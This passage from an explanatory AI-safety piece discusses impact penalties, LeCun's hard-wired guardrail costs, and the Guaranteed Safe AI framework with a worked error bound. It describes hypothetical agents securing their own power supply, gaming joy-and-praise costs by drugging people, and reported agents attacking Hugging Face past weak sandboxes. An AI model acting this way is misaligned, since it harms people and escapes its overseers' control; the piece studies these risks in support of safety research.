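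Readers worried most about what Turner calls clinginess. The penalty applies to any unlisted change, whoever causes it, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. In the extreme case, it would put everything that might break into protective storage. One commenter on the post pointed out that penalising only immediate effects wouldn't solve this, because the agent could then leave a vase to topple over after it had gone. Another suggested counting only changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing, which requires a model of what would have happened in that case. Turner replied that this helps only partly, since people respond to what the agent does. If it cures patients, they go on to break more things than they would have if still ill, and the agent is penalised for that.

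### What goes into LeCun's guardrails?

LeCun's planner checks guardrail costs before it acts, but someone has to write those costs. Ivan Vendrov's forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun's 2022 paper calls for cost terms that act as safety guardrails but doesn't specify them. A commenter objected that the paper never mentions how hard it is to specify human values, or the possibility of learning them from people.

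In the passages Byrnes collected on the hard-wired intrinsic cost, the paper suggests high costs for pain, hunger and dangerous tools, and low costs for receiving praise or perceiving joy in nearby people. He argues that a capable agent with a cost for low battery charge would have a reason to secure its own power supply in case people chose not to recharge it. He doesn't expect the terms for praise and joy to make up for this. If engineers trained a network to recognise joy, praise and company in video, an agent could score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine. Byrnes finds no strong reason in the paper to think the agent wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would. He believes that a solution may exist, since people have motives such as kindness, but that nobody yet knows how to write one down. A reply to his post, *H-JEPA might be technically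 alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet his objections.

The argument concerns systems that can invent plans far outside their training data, so it applies only weakly to a warehouse robot with a short list of forbidden areas. But one passage Byrnes quotes affects any owner who wants to add a rule after training. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". The remaining place to add a rule is the configurator, the module that adjusts the others for each task. According to Vendrov's post, LeCun suggests that it might set only the relative weights of a few hard-wired drives. If so, owners could not use it to add a rule about something none of those drives covers. LeCun would have to relax one of these restrictions before owners could forbid B.

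Vendrov also sees an advantage in the agent's explicit planning, because people could inspect a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carries it out. A commenter doubted this, asking how anyone could reliably identify which part of a learned model represents a human being when the model's internal description may be unreadable and keep changing.

LeCun argues that safety is an engineering problem. In Forlini's interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he called recent incidents with AI agents, including the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, reports that he told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that future objective-driven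 systems could assess safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this wouldn't be simple but said engineers could solve it.

These statements are mainly about enforcing a rule, while his critics are asking what the rule should be. A better sandbox helps enforce rules that engineers can state exactly, such as "stay off the public internet". But LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If that is right, the instructions left out something their writers cared about, which is the critics' point. A planner that checked every constraint before acting would still miss any constraint that nobody had written.

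### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat the rule as a separate component. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three things:

- a world model that covers all future effects relevant to safety, erring on the side of caution where possible
- a safety specification, the property that the system should satisfy
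- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification in that model

A shield for a small map already fits this description. Its abstract model lists what can happen, an automaton expresses the rule, and the backward calculation provides the proof. The aim is to do the same for much more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues say that how detailed the model must be depends on the specification and on where people use the system, so it need not cover everything. For example, keeping a robot out of B requires a model of its movements, while guaranteeing that an assistant never deceives anyone would require a model of what people come to believe.

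The objection to shields applies here as well, because the guarantee is only as good as the model. The specification is a further source of error. Suppose the owners are 98 per cent confident in the model and 95 per cent confident that the specification covers every harm they care about. The verifier then proves that the probability of a violation is at most 0.1 per cent. Adding up the ways to go wrong, they can be sure only that the probability of harm is at most

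2 + 5 + 0.1 = 7.1 per cent

A proof ten times as strong would lower the figure to 7.01 per cent. The definition allows for a set of specifications, so the owners could verify a plan against several versions of a rule they are unsure how to phrase. This protects them if at least one version covers the harm.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been on the model and the verifier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design as a research area, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites work on learning world models whose simplification error can be measured, and work on using learned models to improve a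 policy with a safety guarantee. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't report a finished system. Such a system could help owners prove that a robot stays out of B, and perhaps that it spills nothing. To use it against deception, they would first have to write a definition that separates the assistant's lie about the flight from its mistake.
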